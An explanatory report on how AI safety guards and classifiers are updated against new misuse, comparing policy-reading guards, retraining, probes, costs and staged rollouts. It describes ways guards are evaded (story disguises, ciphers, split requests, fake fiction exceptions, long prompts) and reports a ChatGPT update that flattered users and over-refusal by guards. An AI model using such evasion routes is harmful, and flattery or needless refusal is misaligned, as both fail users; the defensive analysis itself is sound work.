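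When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and has Safety Reasoner use a lot of computing power to apply them. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total compute. OpenAI then adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the model. Safety Reasoner also checks images and Sora 2 videos step by step as they are being generated.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. Both sizes of the model beat GPT-5 Thinking, a general model that OpenAI describes as much larger. On a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022, gpt-oss-safeguard scored slightly higher than every other model tested. On ToxicChat, a collection of real queries to a chatbot, it scored slightly lower than GPT-5 Thinking and Safety Reasoner. These tests did not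 include a classifier trained on a large set of good examples, though OpenAI suggests that training one may be worth the time for complex risks.

Reasoning is also slow and expensive, so OpenAI puts fast classifiers in front of Safety Reasoner. In some cases, the company starts showing the answer while the check is still running and steps in if the check finds a problem. Users don't have to wait for the check, but some may see part of a harmful answer before it is stopped.

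### From category lists to written policies

Guards that read a written policy predate gpt-oss-safeguard. Llama Guard, which Meta first released in 2023, takes a list of unsafe content categories in its prompt. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) reproduces the format. An operator can edit the list, but Meta trained the model on a fixed set of categories, and it adapts poorly to very different ones. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 13 when given a custom category covering any breach of a supplied policy.

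In August 2023, OpenAI proposed having GPT-4 apply written content policies directly, and promised that policy changes would take hours. GPT-4 could follow instructions far better than a small guard, but *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of such models at cents per request in many cases, which is too expensive for platforms that make billions of decisions a day. Several groups have since tried to train small models to apply written policies.

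A model trained under a single policy can learn what hate speech usually looks like and ignore the definition it is given. To prevent this, Chakrabarti and colleagues, most of them at the company Zentropi or at Stanford, trained their guard, CoPE, on policies that contradict each other. They wrote a moderate policy for each of seven topics, such as hate speech and drug sales, and then made stricter and more lenient versions. For some topics they also removed single definitions, for example by taking one group off a hate speech policy's list of protected groups. The same post then needed different labels under different policies, so the model could get them right only by using the policy text.

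CoPE has 9 billion parameters and answers with a single digit in under 200 milliseconds. On hate speech, under unseen versions of the policy, it reached an F1 score of 91, compared with 87 for the much larger GPT-4o. Its worst published score was 73, on harassment, where GPT-4o scored 30. The tests used new policies on familiar topics, so they don't show how CoPE would handle a policy on an unfamiliar topic such as gambling.

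DynaGuard, from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, is instead trained on a wide variety of policies. Its developers combined about 5,000 rules into 40,000 policies, many of them about business matters such as discounts and refunds. They then tested a small model on rules that appeared in none of the training policies. Its F1 score was 27 before any of this training, 33 after training on ordinary safety examples, and 75 after training on the varied policies. The small gain from safety examples suggests that experience with harmful content does little to teach a model to apply new rules.

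According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), NVIDIA's guard learned from reasoning written by a larger model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* suggests using the guard for rules such as "no financial advice". Developers can turn the reasoning off for speed, though NVIDIA recommends leaving it on for complex or new policies. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard gives its verdict first and explains it only on request. The guard in *LPG* (2026) first works out the user's real intent, then picks the relevant rules and names the ones the request breaks. After a mistake, whoever maintains the policy can use the named rules to see where to look.

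### How well do they follow unfamiliar policies?

In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested their own guard and DynaGuard on each other's test sets. DynaGuard's test set, DynaBench, consists of conversations between chatbots and users, while AdaGuard's, AdaptiveSafety, consists mostly of records of AI agents at work. About half the examples in each set break the policy, so a guard that guessed would be right about half the time.

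| Model | Correct on DynaBench | Correct on AdaptiveSafety |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 80.1% | 64.1% |
| AdaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 76.8% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.2, a general model | 83.1% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, trained on fixed categories | 51.9% | 58.9% |

Both specialized guards did better on their own developers' test, and DynaGuard scored 16 points lower on the other developer's test. A guard may therefore score well on unseen policies only because they resemble the ones it was trained on. Qwen3Guard did little better than guessing, even though it also received the policy.

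A guard trained on long policies can stay accurate on them. AdaGuard had trained on policies with 51 to 100 rules, and it was right 88.4% of the time on policies of that length, about the same as its overall score. Hoover and colleagues found that a model of the kind they built on, without further training, became less accurate as policies grew from one rule to more than 40.

Guards have much more trouble with rules that affect each other. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used AI models to write 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The simplest policy contains only rules that don't affect each other. The next adds exceptions, which can excuse a breach, and conditions, which can make a rule stricter. The hardest rewrites the rules, exceptions and conditions in terms of an invented framework, so that the guard can't rely on prior knowledge about safety. The guard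 has to list exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, usually five to seven.

| Policy | Average number of rules | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 16 | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 29 | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% |
| Invented framework | 33 | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

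These percentages understate how well the guards would do at simply blocking or allowing conversations. A guard that finds five of the six rules a conversation breaks fails the test, even though it would have blocked the conversation. The drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is still a serious concern, because real policies contain many exceptions.

Asking about one rule at a time mostly fixed this, because the researchers had already sorted out which other rules were relevant. Someone has to do that sorting, and the method can require a separate check for each rule, or about 29 per conversation. Asking about one rule at a time didn't help much with invented frameworks. Those are the closest of the three to a harm nobody has seen before, although a real new harm would involve more familiar vocabulary.

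Extra reasoning seems to help mainly on harder policies. DynaGuard's F1 score on its own test was 73.1 with reasoning and 72.5 without. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high, its score hardly changed on separate rules but rose by 14.5 points on invented frameworks. Their measure gives credit for near matches. A developer could therefore use the fast mode for simple policies and the slow mode for policies with many exceptions.

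A guard can also block too much when it is given a real platform's rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two guards the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. One of them, Shieldstral, which its developers had trained to accept different policies, caught most of the posts that broke the rules but also flagged too many harmless ones. Neither guard did better than general-purpose models.

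### Wording and language

An edit that doesn't change a policy's meaning shouldn't change the verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this with general models that judged records of AI agents under a written policy. They reworded the policy in several ways, and three people checked that each version kept the original meaning. They also ran the original policy repeatedly, because a model sometimes gives different verdicts on the same input.

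For three of the four small models, rewording the policy changed more verdicts than rerunning did, by 3.5 to 7.6 percentage points on average. Moving the exceptions from the individual rules to a separate section at the front was the most disruptive edit for two of them, and it changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond the normal variation. Even adding version numbers and review notes changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe, though part of that is probably normal variation. A team that tidies up its policy while adding a clause may therefore change verdicts unrelated to the clause.

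The models did respond to changes in meaning. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. Only one of the 516 changes went in the wrong direction. Rewording alone caused no extra changes in the verdicts of a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so stronger models may largely solve this problem. But a small guard costs much less to run on every request. None of the models in this test was a dedicated guard.

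Rewording the request changes a guard's verdicts less than rewording the policy does, at least for guards that watch AI agents. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that typos and paraphrases in English changed at most 1.4% more of the general guards' verdicts than a control did. Two purpose-built guards were more sensitive to paraphrases, and translation affected them two to three times as much as paraphrasing did. Every guard whose verdicts changed at all was more sensitive to translation than to paraphrase.

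There is little evidence on how well these guards follow policies in languages other than English. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained and tested CoPE only in English. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) includes a multilingual test of the model as a chatbot, which doesn't directly measure how well it classifies content under a policy. NVIDIA's newer guard, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), covers 12 languages and accepts custom policies. Language coverage matters for update speed because Sangfor's automated retraining failed on an attack in a low-resource language. A policy-reading guard would avoid the step that failed, generating synthetic examples, but it would still have to understand the language.

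### What happens when one clause changes?

Suppose that a chatbot company uses this invented policy on scams:

1. Block requests for messages that impersonate a bank, company or public body to get money or passwords.
2. Block requests for advertisements for fake investments.
3. Allow explanations of how scams work.

Some scammers text strangers, pretending to have the wrong number, then befriend whoever replies and ask for money weeks later. A request to write the first text breaks none of these rules, because the text impersonates no institution and advertises nothing. The company notices the problem and quickly adds a fourth rule: "Block wrong-number texts to strangers."

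This stops the scam, but it also blocks someone who texted a stranger by mistake and wants help apologizing. The company then narrows the rule to "Block texts to strangers that pretend to be meant for someone else."

| Request | Original policy | First version of rule 4 | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text posing as a bank and asking for a password | Block | Block | Block |
| A text to a stranger, written as if meant for a friend | Allow (miss) | Block | Block |
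| An apology to a stranger for a text sent by mistake | Allow | Block (false positive) | Allow |
| An explanation of wrong-number scams | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The table assumes the guard follows the policy perfectly. A real guard might also start blocking the explanation in the last row, just because the policy now mentions wrong numbers. Zhang and colleagues found that models often match words in a conversation to words in a rule without checking whether the rule applies.

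Fiction would still be a problem. The company could add an exception for stories, so that a screenwriter could get help with a scene that opens with a fake wrong-number text. But the most common mistakes in SafePyramid's second level involved exceptions. Models often applied one because a single phrase seemed to fit, and missed context that ruled it out, so a scammer who mentioned a screenplay might get past the guard.

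To find such mistakes before release, the company can run a set of old requests under both versions of the policy and look at every verdict that changes. It should also run the old version twice to measure how often verdicts change without an edit. GPT-5.4 mini, one of the models that Weng and colleagues tested, gave a different verdict 6.8% of the time. Verdicts on ordinary requests would probably vary less, because the researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases.

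Chakrabarti and colleagues use a similar comparison to find unclear wording. They have a language model rewrite a policy in different words, label the same posts under both versions, and read only the posts where the labels disagree. Then they clarify the policy and repeat until the two sets of labels match with an F1 score above 90. They say the process is still quite time-consuming. CoPE's good scores therefore come from unusually clear policies, and a clause written in a hurry during an outbreak of abuse may not work as well.

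Some newer research tests policy edits directly. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) shows a guard the same image under two policies that require opposite verdicts, and counts the pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. This catches guards that always block a certain kind of picture regardless of the policy. AdaGuard's training data includes conversations and agent records paired with altered permissions, thresholds or exceptions. But Feng and colleagues' main scores combine these with other examples, so they don't show how often the guard gets both halves of a pair right.

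### Guards that look up past attacks

A developer can also update the reference material a guard uses without changing its weights or policy. *GuardrailAgent* describes a system with three stores of such material: known jailbreak prompts, summaries of jailbreak strategies from research papers, and typical answers from jailbroken models. The system compares each request with the first two stores. If the request passes, it compares the chatbot's answer with the third.

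In tests on three older chatbots, GuardrailAgent detected 93% to 94% of jailbreaks, while Llama Guard 4 detected 69% to 73%. GuardrailAgent also wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. It takes an average of 6.8 seconds to check a request and another 3.6 seconds to check the answer. Screening a million requests would cost $6,000 to $9,000. Such a system is too slow for most chat products, but a company could use it on the small share of traffic that looks suspicious.

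The operator chooses how often, such as weekly or monthly, the system searches for new material to add to its stores. The system also saves a prompt as a candidate for the first store when the check on the answer catches a jailbreak that the check on the request missed. When the system started with no stored attacks and used only this feedback, the share of jailbreaks it detected at the request stage rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 jailbreak prompts.

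The system learned fastest when attackers reused a template, because the prompts closely resembled each other. It did much worse on PAIR and a similar method, in which an attacker model keeps rewriting the prompt. The system can learn only from attacks that the first check misses and the second catches. Among jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers from one of the chatbots, the second check caught only 16% of those that got past the first, so the system would learn nothing from the other 84%.

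Nobody tested whether a weekly search works better than a monthly one. The researchers added their collected material in 30 equal steps, and the system matched the older guards after one or two, but the steps don't correspond to weeks or months. If new material appears at random times, it waits an average of three and a half days for a weekly search and about 15 days for a monthly one, in addition to the time it takes someone to notice a jailbreak and publish it.

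A collection of known jailbreaks is also little help against a new harm when the request is in ordinary words. The request for a wrong-number text doesn't resemble any of them, and the chatbot's answer would look like any other friendly message.

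## When is it better to rewrite the policy, and when to retrain?

Rewriting the policy usually works better when the rules have to change. When the rules already forbid something but the guard fails to recognize it, the guard usually needs examples or training. Heavy traffic is another reason to retrain, because a guard that reads the policy uses extra computing power on every request, while retraining uses it only once.

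### Missing rules and missed violations

The invented scam policy had no rule about wrong-number texts, so the company could add one and have the guard apply it the same day. Suppose scammers then start writing their requests for fake bank messages in classical Chinese. Rule 1 already forbids impersonating a bank, and adding "in any language" to it would help only if the guard could read the requests.

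OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when a harm is new or changing, and when a developer has too few examples to train a good classifier. Both are usually true in the first days of a new harm.

Results for CoPE, the small guard that answers with a single digit, suggest that a guard's ability to read the policy matters most when the policy is unusual. On Ethos, a public collection of hate speech, Chakrabarti and colleagues measured an F1 score of 84 for CoPE, 83 for Llama Guard 3 and 82 for ShieldGemma. On their own test, which used stricter and more lenient definitions of hate speech, CoPE scored 91, but ShieldGemma scored 80 and Llama Guard 3 scored 74 because those two apply fixed definitions.

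When misuse takes a new form, the evidence mostly favors retraining. Peng and colleagues found that fine-tuning a guard stopped more altered jailbreaks than showing it similar examples in its prompt. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that none of eight alternative prompts significantly improved a Gemini model that looks for cyberattack requests. The Gemini result is weaker evidence, since a prompt written for one particular jailbreak might do more.

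Some new forms of misuse fall in between. A guard may interpret a role-play request correctly but allow it because it is framed as fiction. Adding a sentence to the policy could fix that, but it couldn't enable the guard to decode a cipher.

### What the closest comparisons found

The obvious experiment is to give a policy-reading guard and a small trained classifier the same change, rewrite the guard's policy, retrain the classifier, and compare accuracy, delay and cost. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. A few papers from 2026 come close, and not all of them support the rule of thumb.

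*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a change in policy using 50,000 posts from the Chinese social network RedNote. The researchers work at Xiaohongshu, the company behind RedNote. Moderators first sorted the posts into four risk levels for hostility between men and women. The researchers then added four exemptions, such as one for people who are simply sad about a lost relationship, which changed the labels of 10,000 posts.

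The CaseLaw system keeps a library of 40,000 past decisions. It summarizes a new post, keeping the riskiest phrases word for word, and finds the 16 most similar cases. The post gets the most common label among the cases that are similar enough. If no case is similar enough, a person decides. To change the policy, staff relabel the affected cases.

The table shows the share of posts that each system sorted correctly, averaged over the four risk levels.

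| System | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the policy in its prompt | 50% | 46% |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 77% | 66% |
| CaseLaw, with relabeled cases | 84% | 83% |

The prompted model did worst, although a change in the policy's boundary should have favored it. But its prompt may not have contained the exemption rules, since the researchers say they used them only to construct the test. The fine-tuned model was probably out of date too, since its score fell about as much as one would expect from changing a fifth of the labels without retraining the model.

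Updating CaseLaw also meant relabeling about 8,000 cases in its library, if the changes were spread evenly. The company could have used those labels to retrain the classifier. Even under the old policy, the prompted model was 27 points behind its fine-tuned version, which suggests that some lines are easier to show with cases than to state in words.

Training can also make a guard better at reading policies. *PolicyShiftGuard* tests guards on pairs of cases that call for opposite verdicts. GPT-5.4 got both verdicts right in 46% of pairs and took about a second per image. A 7-billion-parameter guard trained on such pairs got both right in 72% and took 0.16 seconds. Its F1 score was 87 on the kinds of policy it had trained on but 67 on unfamiliar kinds, so a large enough change in policy may still require retraining.

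Requests in new forms also produced exceptions. The Gemini researchers compared prompted models with probes, which are small classifiers that read the main model's activations. They trained the probes on cyberattack requests but not on jailbreaks, then tested them on publicly known jailbreaks and on requests that another model had rewritten as stories.

| Guard | Known jailbreaks missed | Story disguises missed | Ordinary requests wrongly flagged |
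|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 10.6% | 33.9% | 0.2% |
| The researchers' preferred probe | 2.4% | 42.5% | 0.7% |
| Simple linear probe | 70.5% | 47.6% | 1.1% |

A capable general model can make an update unnecessary for some new forms of misuse, but not reliably. Without any update, Flash missed about one in five requests disguised as stories, while the preferred probe missed more than two in five. However, the more capable Pro missed more of these than Flash did, and the preferred probe did better than either prompted model on the known jailbreaks. Both models date from 2025, and current ones may well catch more. One guard in Sangfor's tests also handled classical Chinese well without any update.

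*Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted judges with two small classifiers on requests from datasets the classifiers had not been trained on. The best judge, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an F1 score of 77, compared with 55 for the smaller classifier, which has 150 million parameters, and 39 for Llama Guard 4. The comparison favors the best judge, because that judge used the rules of the benchmark that supplied most of the test data. The labels also describe the original requests, although the guards were judging the answers.

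The smaller classifier missed half of the attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. A larger version with 400 million parameters missed 12% of them, but flagged 13% of all answers in the test, compared with 5% for the smaller one.

### What each approach costs

Suppose retraining a classifier costs *R* more up front than editing a policy, but the classifier then costs *c* less per request than a guard that reads the policy. Retraining is cheaper overall if the service handles more than *R*/*c* requests before it needs another update.

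For *R*, suppose retraining follows Sangfor's timetable, in which machines run for 14 hours. Eight graphics processors at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost $224. If retraining also takes eight more hours of staff time than a policy edit, at $100 an hour, *R* is $1,024.

*RealGuard* (2026) gives timings for estimating *c*: 792 milliseconds per request for a guard that writes out its reasoning and 29 for Llama Guard 3. If the policy-reading guard takes as long as the first, the trained classifier takes as long as the second, and each processor handles one request at a time, the extra 763 milliseconds cost $424 per million requests. Retraining then becomes cheaper after about 2.4 million requests.

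A policy-reading guard that answers with a single digit is cheaper to run. CoPE answers in less than 200 milliseconds, so its extra cost is at most $95 per million requests, and retraining becomes cheaper after about 11 million requests.

| Requests per day | Extra daily cost of the reasoning guard | Time until retraining is cheaper than the reasoning guard | Time until retraining is cheaper than the single-digit guard |
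|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $4 | 8 months | 3 years |
| 1 million | $424 | 2.4 days | 11 days |
| 100 million | $42,400 | 35 minutes | 2.6 hours |

A small service that changes its rules every month should therefore edit the policy. It would pay about $127 a month for the reasoning guard, compared with $1,024 for each retraining. A very large service should retrain for any change it expects to keep for more than a few hours. If a service faces five new threats a month, which was Sangfor's rate in spring 2026, and retrains separately for each, the two approaches cost the same at about 400,000 requests a day.

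These results could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A processor that handles 20 requests at once would raise the break-even point for the reasoning guard from 2.4 million requests to 48 million. On the other hand, Jeon and colleagues measured a much larger gap between guards on older hardware. On a machine that rents for $22 an hour, Llama Guard 4 checked 1.3 conversations a second, or about $4,700 per million, while their smaller classifier checked 245 a second, or about $25 per million. At those costs, retraining would pay off after 220,000 requests.

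Reasoning may also get faster. *RealGuard* describes a guard that reasons in internal numbers instead of words. It takes 57 milliseconds and scores slightly higher than the guard that takes 792 milliseconds. If policy-reading guards could work this way without losing accuracy, the break-even point would rise to more than 60 million requests.

The calculation leaves out the harm done while a classifier is in training, which for a serious threat could matter far more than the computing bill. It also leaves out how long users wait. A delay of nearly a second per message is tolerable in some products, but one general model in the image tests took 13 seconds per image when it reasoned before answering.

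### Combining a fast classifier with a policy-reading guard

A company can avoid most of the running cost by letting a cheap classifier, such as a probe, handle the clear cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a system with two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows requests below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a prompted model. When it sent 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its error rate was lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. The paper reports that such a combination can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Past a certain point, sending more requests to Flash made the results worse.

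*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested a similar arrangement for spotting high-stakes conversations. The arrangement matched the best prompted model while using a fraction of the compute.

This arrangement can miss new harms. If the fast classifier labels a request harmless with high confidence, the request never reaches the policy-reading guard, and a new clause in the policy has no effect on it. OpenAI's fast classifiers partly avoid this because they flag whole topics. A changed rule about biology can therefore take effect at once, but a rule about gambling would have no effect until the system also sent gambling requests to the guard.

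A temporary routing rule can fill that gap. For example, the company could send every request that mentions bets or odds to the policy-reading guard. The rule can be crude because it only decides which requests get a closer look. If a harmless request matches the rule, the check uses some computing time and the user waits briefly, but still gets an answer.

The policy-reading guard can also produce training data for a fast classifier. At the prices above, labeling 50,000 recent requests with the reasoning guard would cost about $22, far less than running it on all traffic. A moderation tool built on GPT-4 produced most of CoPE's training labels in a similar way, by applying written policies to posts.

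However, the classifier will learn the labeler's mistakes. Jeon and colleagues labeled 563,000 examples by a majority vote of seven judges, whose agreement was only 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping only the examples on which the judges largely agreed raised this to about 0.8 but removed 45% of the data, including most of the difficult cases. Labeling by another model also works poorly when misuse takes a new form that the labeler can't read.

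### Probes as a cheap update

Retraining itself can be made much cheaper with probes. For each token, the main model has already computed a long list of activations, *x*. A linear probe, the simplest kind, turns them into a score:

*z* = *w* · *x* + *b*

Training the probe changes only its weights *w* and constant *b*. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 neighboring tokens during training, so that one odd word can't get a whole answer flagged. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

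The best probe let through about 1.4% of the successful jailbreaks in a test set, nearly matching a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Training it on more than a quarter of the available data didn't help. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores stopped more attacks than either did alone. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

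Real examples seem especially valuable for updating a probe. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, probes did better than every prompted model once they were trained on samples from the setting where they would be used. Adding synthetic examples still helped when 256 real ones were available.

Even so, a probe can't follow a written rule, so someone has to supply examples of each new threat, and each new main model needs its own probe. A simple linear probe in the Gemini tests also missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts. Training a probe on long prompts fixed this but cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones. Redesigning the probe so that averaging wouldn't hide a short harmful passage gave similar results at lower cost.

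### One new scam, three responses

Suppose a chatbot company with a million requests a day learns of the wrong-number scam at 9 a.m. on Monday. It can retrain in 16 hours, as fast as Sangfor, and needs two hours to test a policy edit and ten to test and review a new classifier. All of these times except Sangfor's 16 hours are invented.

| Time | Policy-reading guard alone | Trained classifier alone | Combination |
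|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Staff confirm the scam and draft a clause | Staff confirm the scam and describe it | Staff do both |
| 11 a.m. | Staff test the clause on old requests | Models start writing training examples | Both jobs run side by side |
| 1 p.m. | The clause takes effect for all traffic | The scam still works | The clause takes effect, and a temporary rule sends requests for texts to strangers to the policy-reading guard |
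| Tuesday, 1 a.m. | No change | Training ends and testing begins | Training ends, partly on requests that the policy-reading guard labeled on Monday |
| 11 a.m. | No change | The new classifier goes live | The new classifier goes live and the temporary rule ends |
| Time exposed after the report | 4 hours | 26 hours | 4 hours |

With the costs assumed above, using only the policy-reading guard adds $424 a day for as long as the company uses it. Using only the classifier has a one-time cost of about $1,000. Combining them costs about the same as the classifier, plus roughly $8 for the temporary checks if 2% of requests need them. But the company then has to maintain two guards, which may classify borderline requests differently.

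If the threat were fake bank messages in classical Chinese, the new clause would probably have no effect on Monday afternoon. The company could instead send all requests in classical Chinese to its most capable model for checking, and test within an hour or two whether that model understands them. If it doesn't, the company would have to choose between blocking everything in classical Chinese, including students' homework, and leaving the gap open until Tuesday.

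## What delays the release of a finished fix?

A fix that works in the laboratory can wait days or weeks for release, mainly because its developer has to check it for side effects. A new guard may block harmless requests that the old one allowed, or let through attacks that the old one blocked. Tests on stored requests find some of these faults. To find the rest, developers try the fix on live traffic and release it in stages. Until they finish, the misuse it is meant to stop still works for some or all users.

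### What 0.1 percentage points costs

Suppose a chatbot service gets ten million requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, and a new guard wrongly blocks 0.1 percentage points more of the harmless ones than the old guard did. That is about 10,000 extra refusals a day. Whether the new guard is worth those refusals depends on how common the attack is. The table is based on the assumption that the old guard missed every attack of this kind and the new one stops 95%.

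| Share of requests that are attacks | Attacks stopped per day | Harmless requests blocked per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | About 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | About 105 |
| 1 in 10 million | About 1 | About 10,500 |

If the attack can be used to obtain help with a biological weapon, even the trade-off in the last row might be acceptable. If it only produces gambling tips, the trade-off in the middle row already looks bad. A refusal does less harm when another model answers instead, as happens with Fable 5. Anthropic released that model's new cybersecurity classifier even though it produces more false positives in routine coding.

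A rise of 0.1 percentage points in the refusal rate is large for a good guard. The final system from Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of real traffic, so such a rise would triple its refusals. The four systems they compare flagged between 0.036% and 0.073%.

Small tests can't measure such slight differences in refusal rates. When Sharma and colleagues tested an earlier Anthropic classifier on 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. A rise of 0.1 points would have been only five conversations, few enough that the rise could be partly due to chance.

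### Fast signatures and slow models

Cisco sells guards that screen traffic for other companies' AI products. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*, describe how it updates them. Every night, software collects new research papers and security reports, and gives each threat a priority score from 0 to 5:

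*P* = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) / 3

*T* is the priority of the attack technique, *M* is the priority of the models it affects, *S* is the credibility of the source, and *E* is how easy the attack is to carry out and to build a defense against. Preprints get a low credibility score, so an analyst may take longer to get to a jailbreak known only from a preprint.

If the attack follows a recognizable template, an analyst writes a signature, a fixed pattern that matches it. The signature then goes through three stages:

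1. Software scans all of Cisco's stored prompts with the old and new sets of signatures, and staff inspect the differences.
2. The complete guard, with the new signature, rescans a large collection of prompts. This is quick because the learned models haven't changed, so the system can reuse their earlier scores.
3. Customers receive the signature gradually.

A signature is fairly safe to release quickly because staff can see exactly which stored prompts it matches. Swanda and colleagues don't say how many hours this takes.

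A retrained model takes "several days to weeks" to release, because retraining can change verdicts on requests unrelated to the attack. Cisco runs the new version alongside the current one on selected prompts, and staff study where the two disagree. If the new model keeps making the same mistake, they may write a signature to correct it. The new version then runs silently on live traffic before customers move to it. At each stage, staff compare false positives, misses and total flagged requests.

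Checking a guard's false positive rate requires very accurate labels. If people wrongly label one harmless request in 200 as an attack, they can't verify that the guard blocks only one harmless request in 1,000.

Cisco installs each new version of a guard beside the old one and never alters a version already in service. Software decides which version handles a customer's requests, and staff undo a bad release by sending those requests back to the old version. Engineers can release unrelated repairs without waiting for the detection tests to finish. Swanda and colleagues say production use has validated this design, but they give no figures for how often releases failed or how quickly customers moved to new versions.

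A new version also has to keep blocking old attacks. Sangfor's release rule allows a loss of up to 5 points on each earlier threat. Ming and colleagues compare each new guard only with its predecessor, so small losses could add up over several updates without any version failing the test. That didn't happen in the six published updates. For example, the score on classical Chinese was 96.7 after its own update and 96.2 after the last one.

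Having a person confirm each threat before retraining also takes time, but this makes the training data harder for attackers to corrupt with misleading examples.

### Silent trials and gradual release

In a silent trial, or shadow deployment, the new guard flags requests but doesn't block them. Anthropic's lasted a month, but a large service doesn't need that long to measure the guard's average flag rate. A service with ten million requests a day receives about 417,000 an hour. A guard that flags 0.05% of them would flag about 210, and one that flags 0.15% would flag about 625, a difference far too large to be due to chance. A service with 10,000 requests a day would need six weeks to receive as many requests.

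The overall rate can hide a serious problem, however. If a new guard wrongly blocks 1,000 requests a day from a single hospital, the rate rises by only 0.01 points, but the product could become useless there. A longer trial is more likely to include unusual customers and rare tasks. But it won't reveal attacks that neither guard recognizes, and the new guard protects nobody during the trial.

After the trial, a company might switch the fix on for 1% of users, then 10%, then half, then everyone. The average user gets the fix 2.4 days after the first stage begins if each stage lasts a day, or 2.4 hours after if each lasts an hour. A determined attacker with several accounts may be able to find one without the fix, so the company can't count on having stopped them until everyone has it.

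Releasing an update in stages only helps if somebody measures the right thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made the main model in ChatGPT flatter users and encourage harmful impulses. The update did well in the company's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, finishing on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI edited the model's written instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. A guard is smaller and could probably be rolled back faster, especially if the old version is still running beside it.

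### The CrowdStrike failure

A well-known failure in computer security shows the risk of skipping these steps. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services.

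CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike released new versions of the software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released new detection rules, which it calls Rapid Response Content, without stages. These rules are data that the software reads, not program code. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released two new rules at 04:09 UTC on July 19 and withdrew the faulty update 78 minutes later.

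CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition for this type of rule, which listed 21 inputs, and the software, which supplied only 20. When one of the new rules became the first to check the 21st input, the software read past the end of its list. Because the software was running in the kernel, the core of the operating system, this crashed Windows too.

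The fault had escaped every check for almost five months:

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Tests before the software's release in February | The test rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it |
| Stress test in March | The test rule again accepted any value |
| Four earlier rules of this type, in real use since March | They also accepted any value |
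| Automatic validator | It assumed that the software would supply all 21 inputs |
| Staged release | CrowdStrike didn't use it for detection rules |

CrowdStrike took the earlier successes as a reason to trust the new rules, which made matters worse. Staying a version or two behind on the software protected customers only if their version was older than the one released in February. The update was a routine change to gather data about possible new attack techniques, but it went out by the fast route because all such rules did.

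CrowdStrike then corrected the miscount and made the software check the length of its list before reading from it. It now tests every new rule. Previously, once it had tested a type of rule, it relied on the validator to check later rules of that type. It also tests every input with a specific value. It releases new rules to a small group of machines first, then to larger groups, and waits at each stage to check for crashes or a jump in false positives. Customers can decide when and where to install them.

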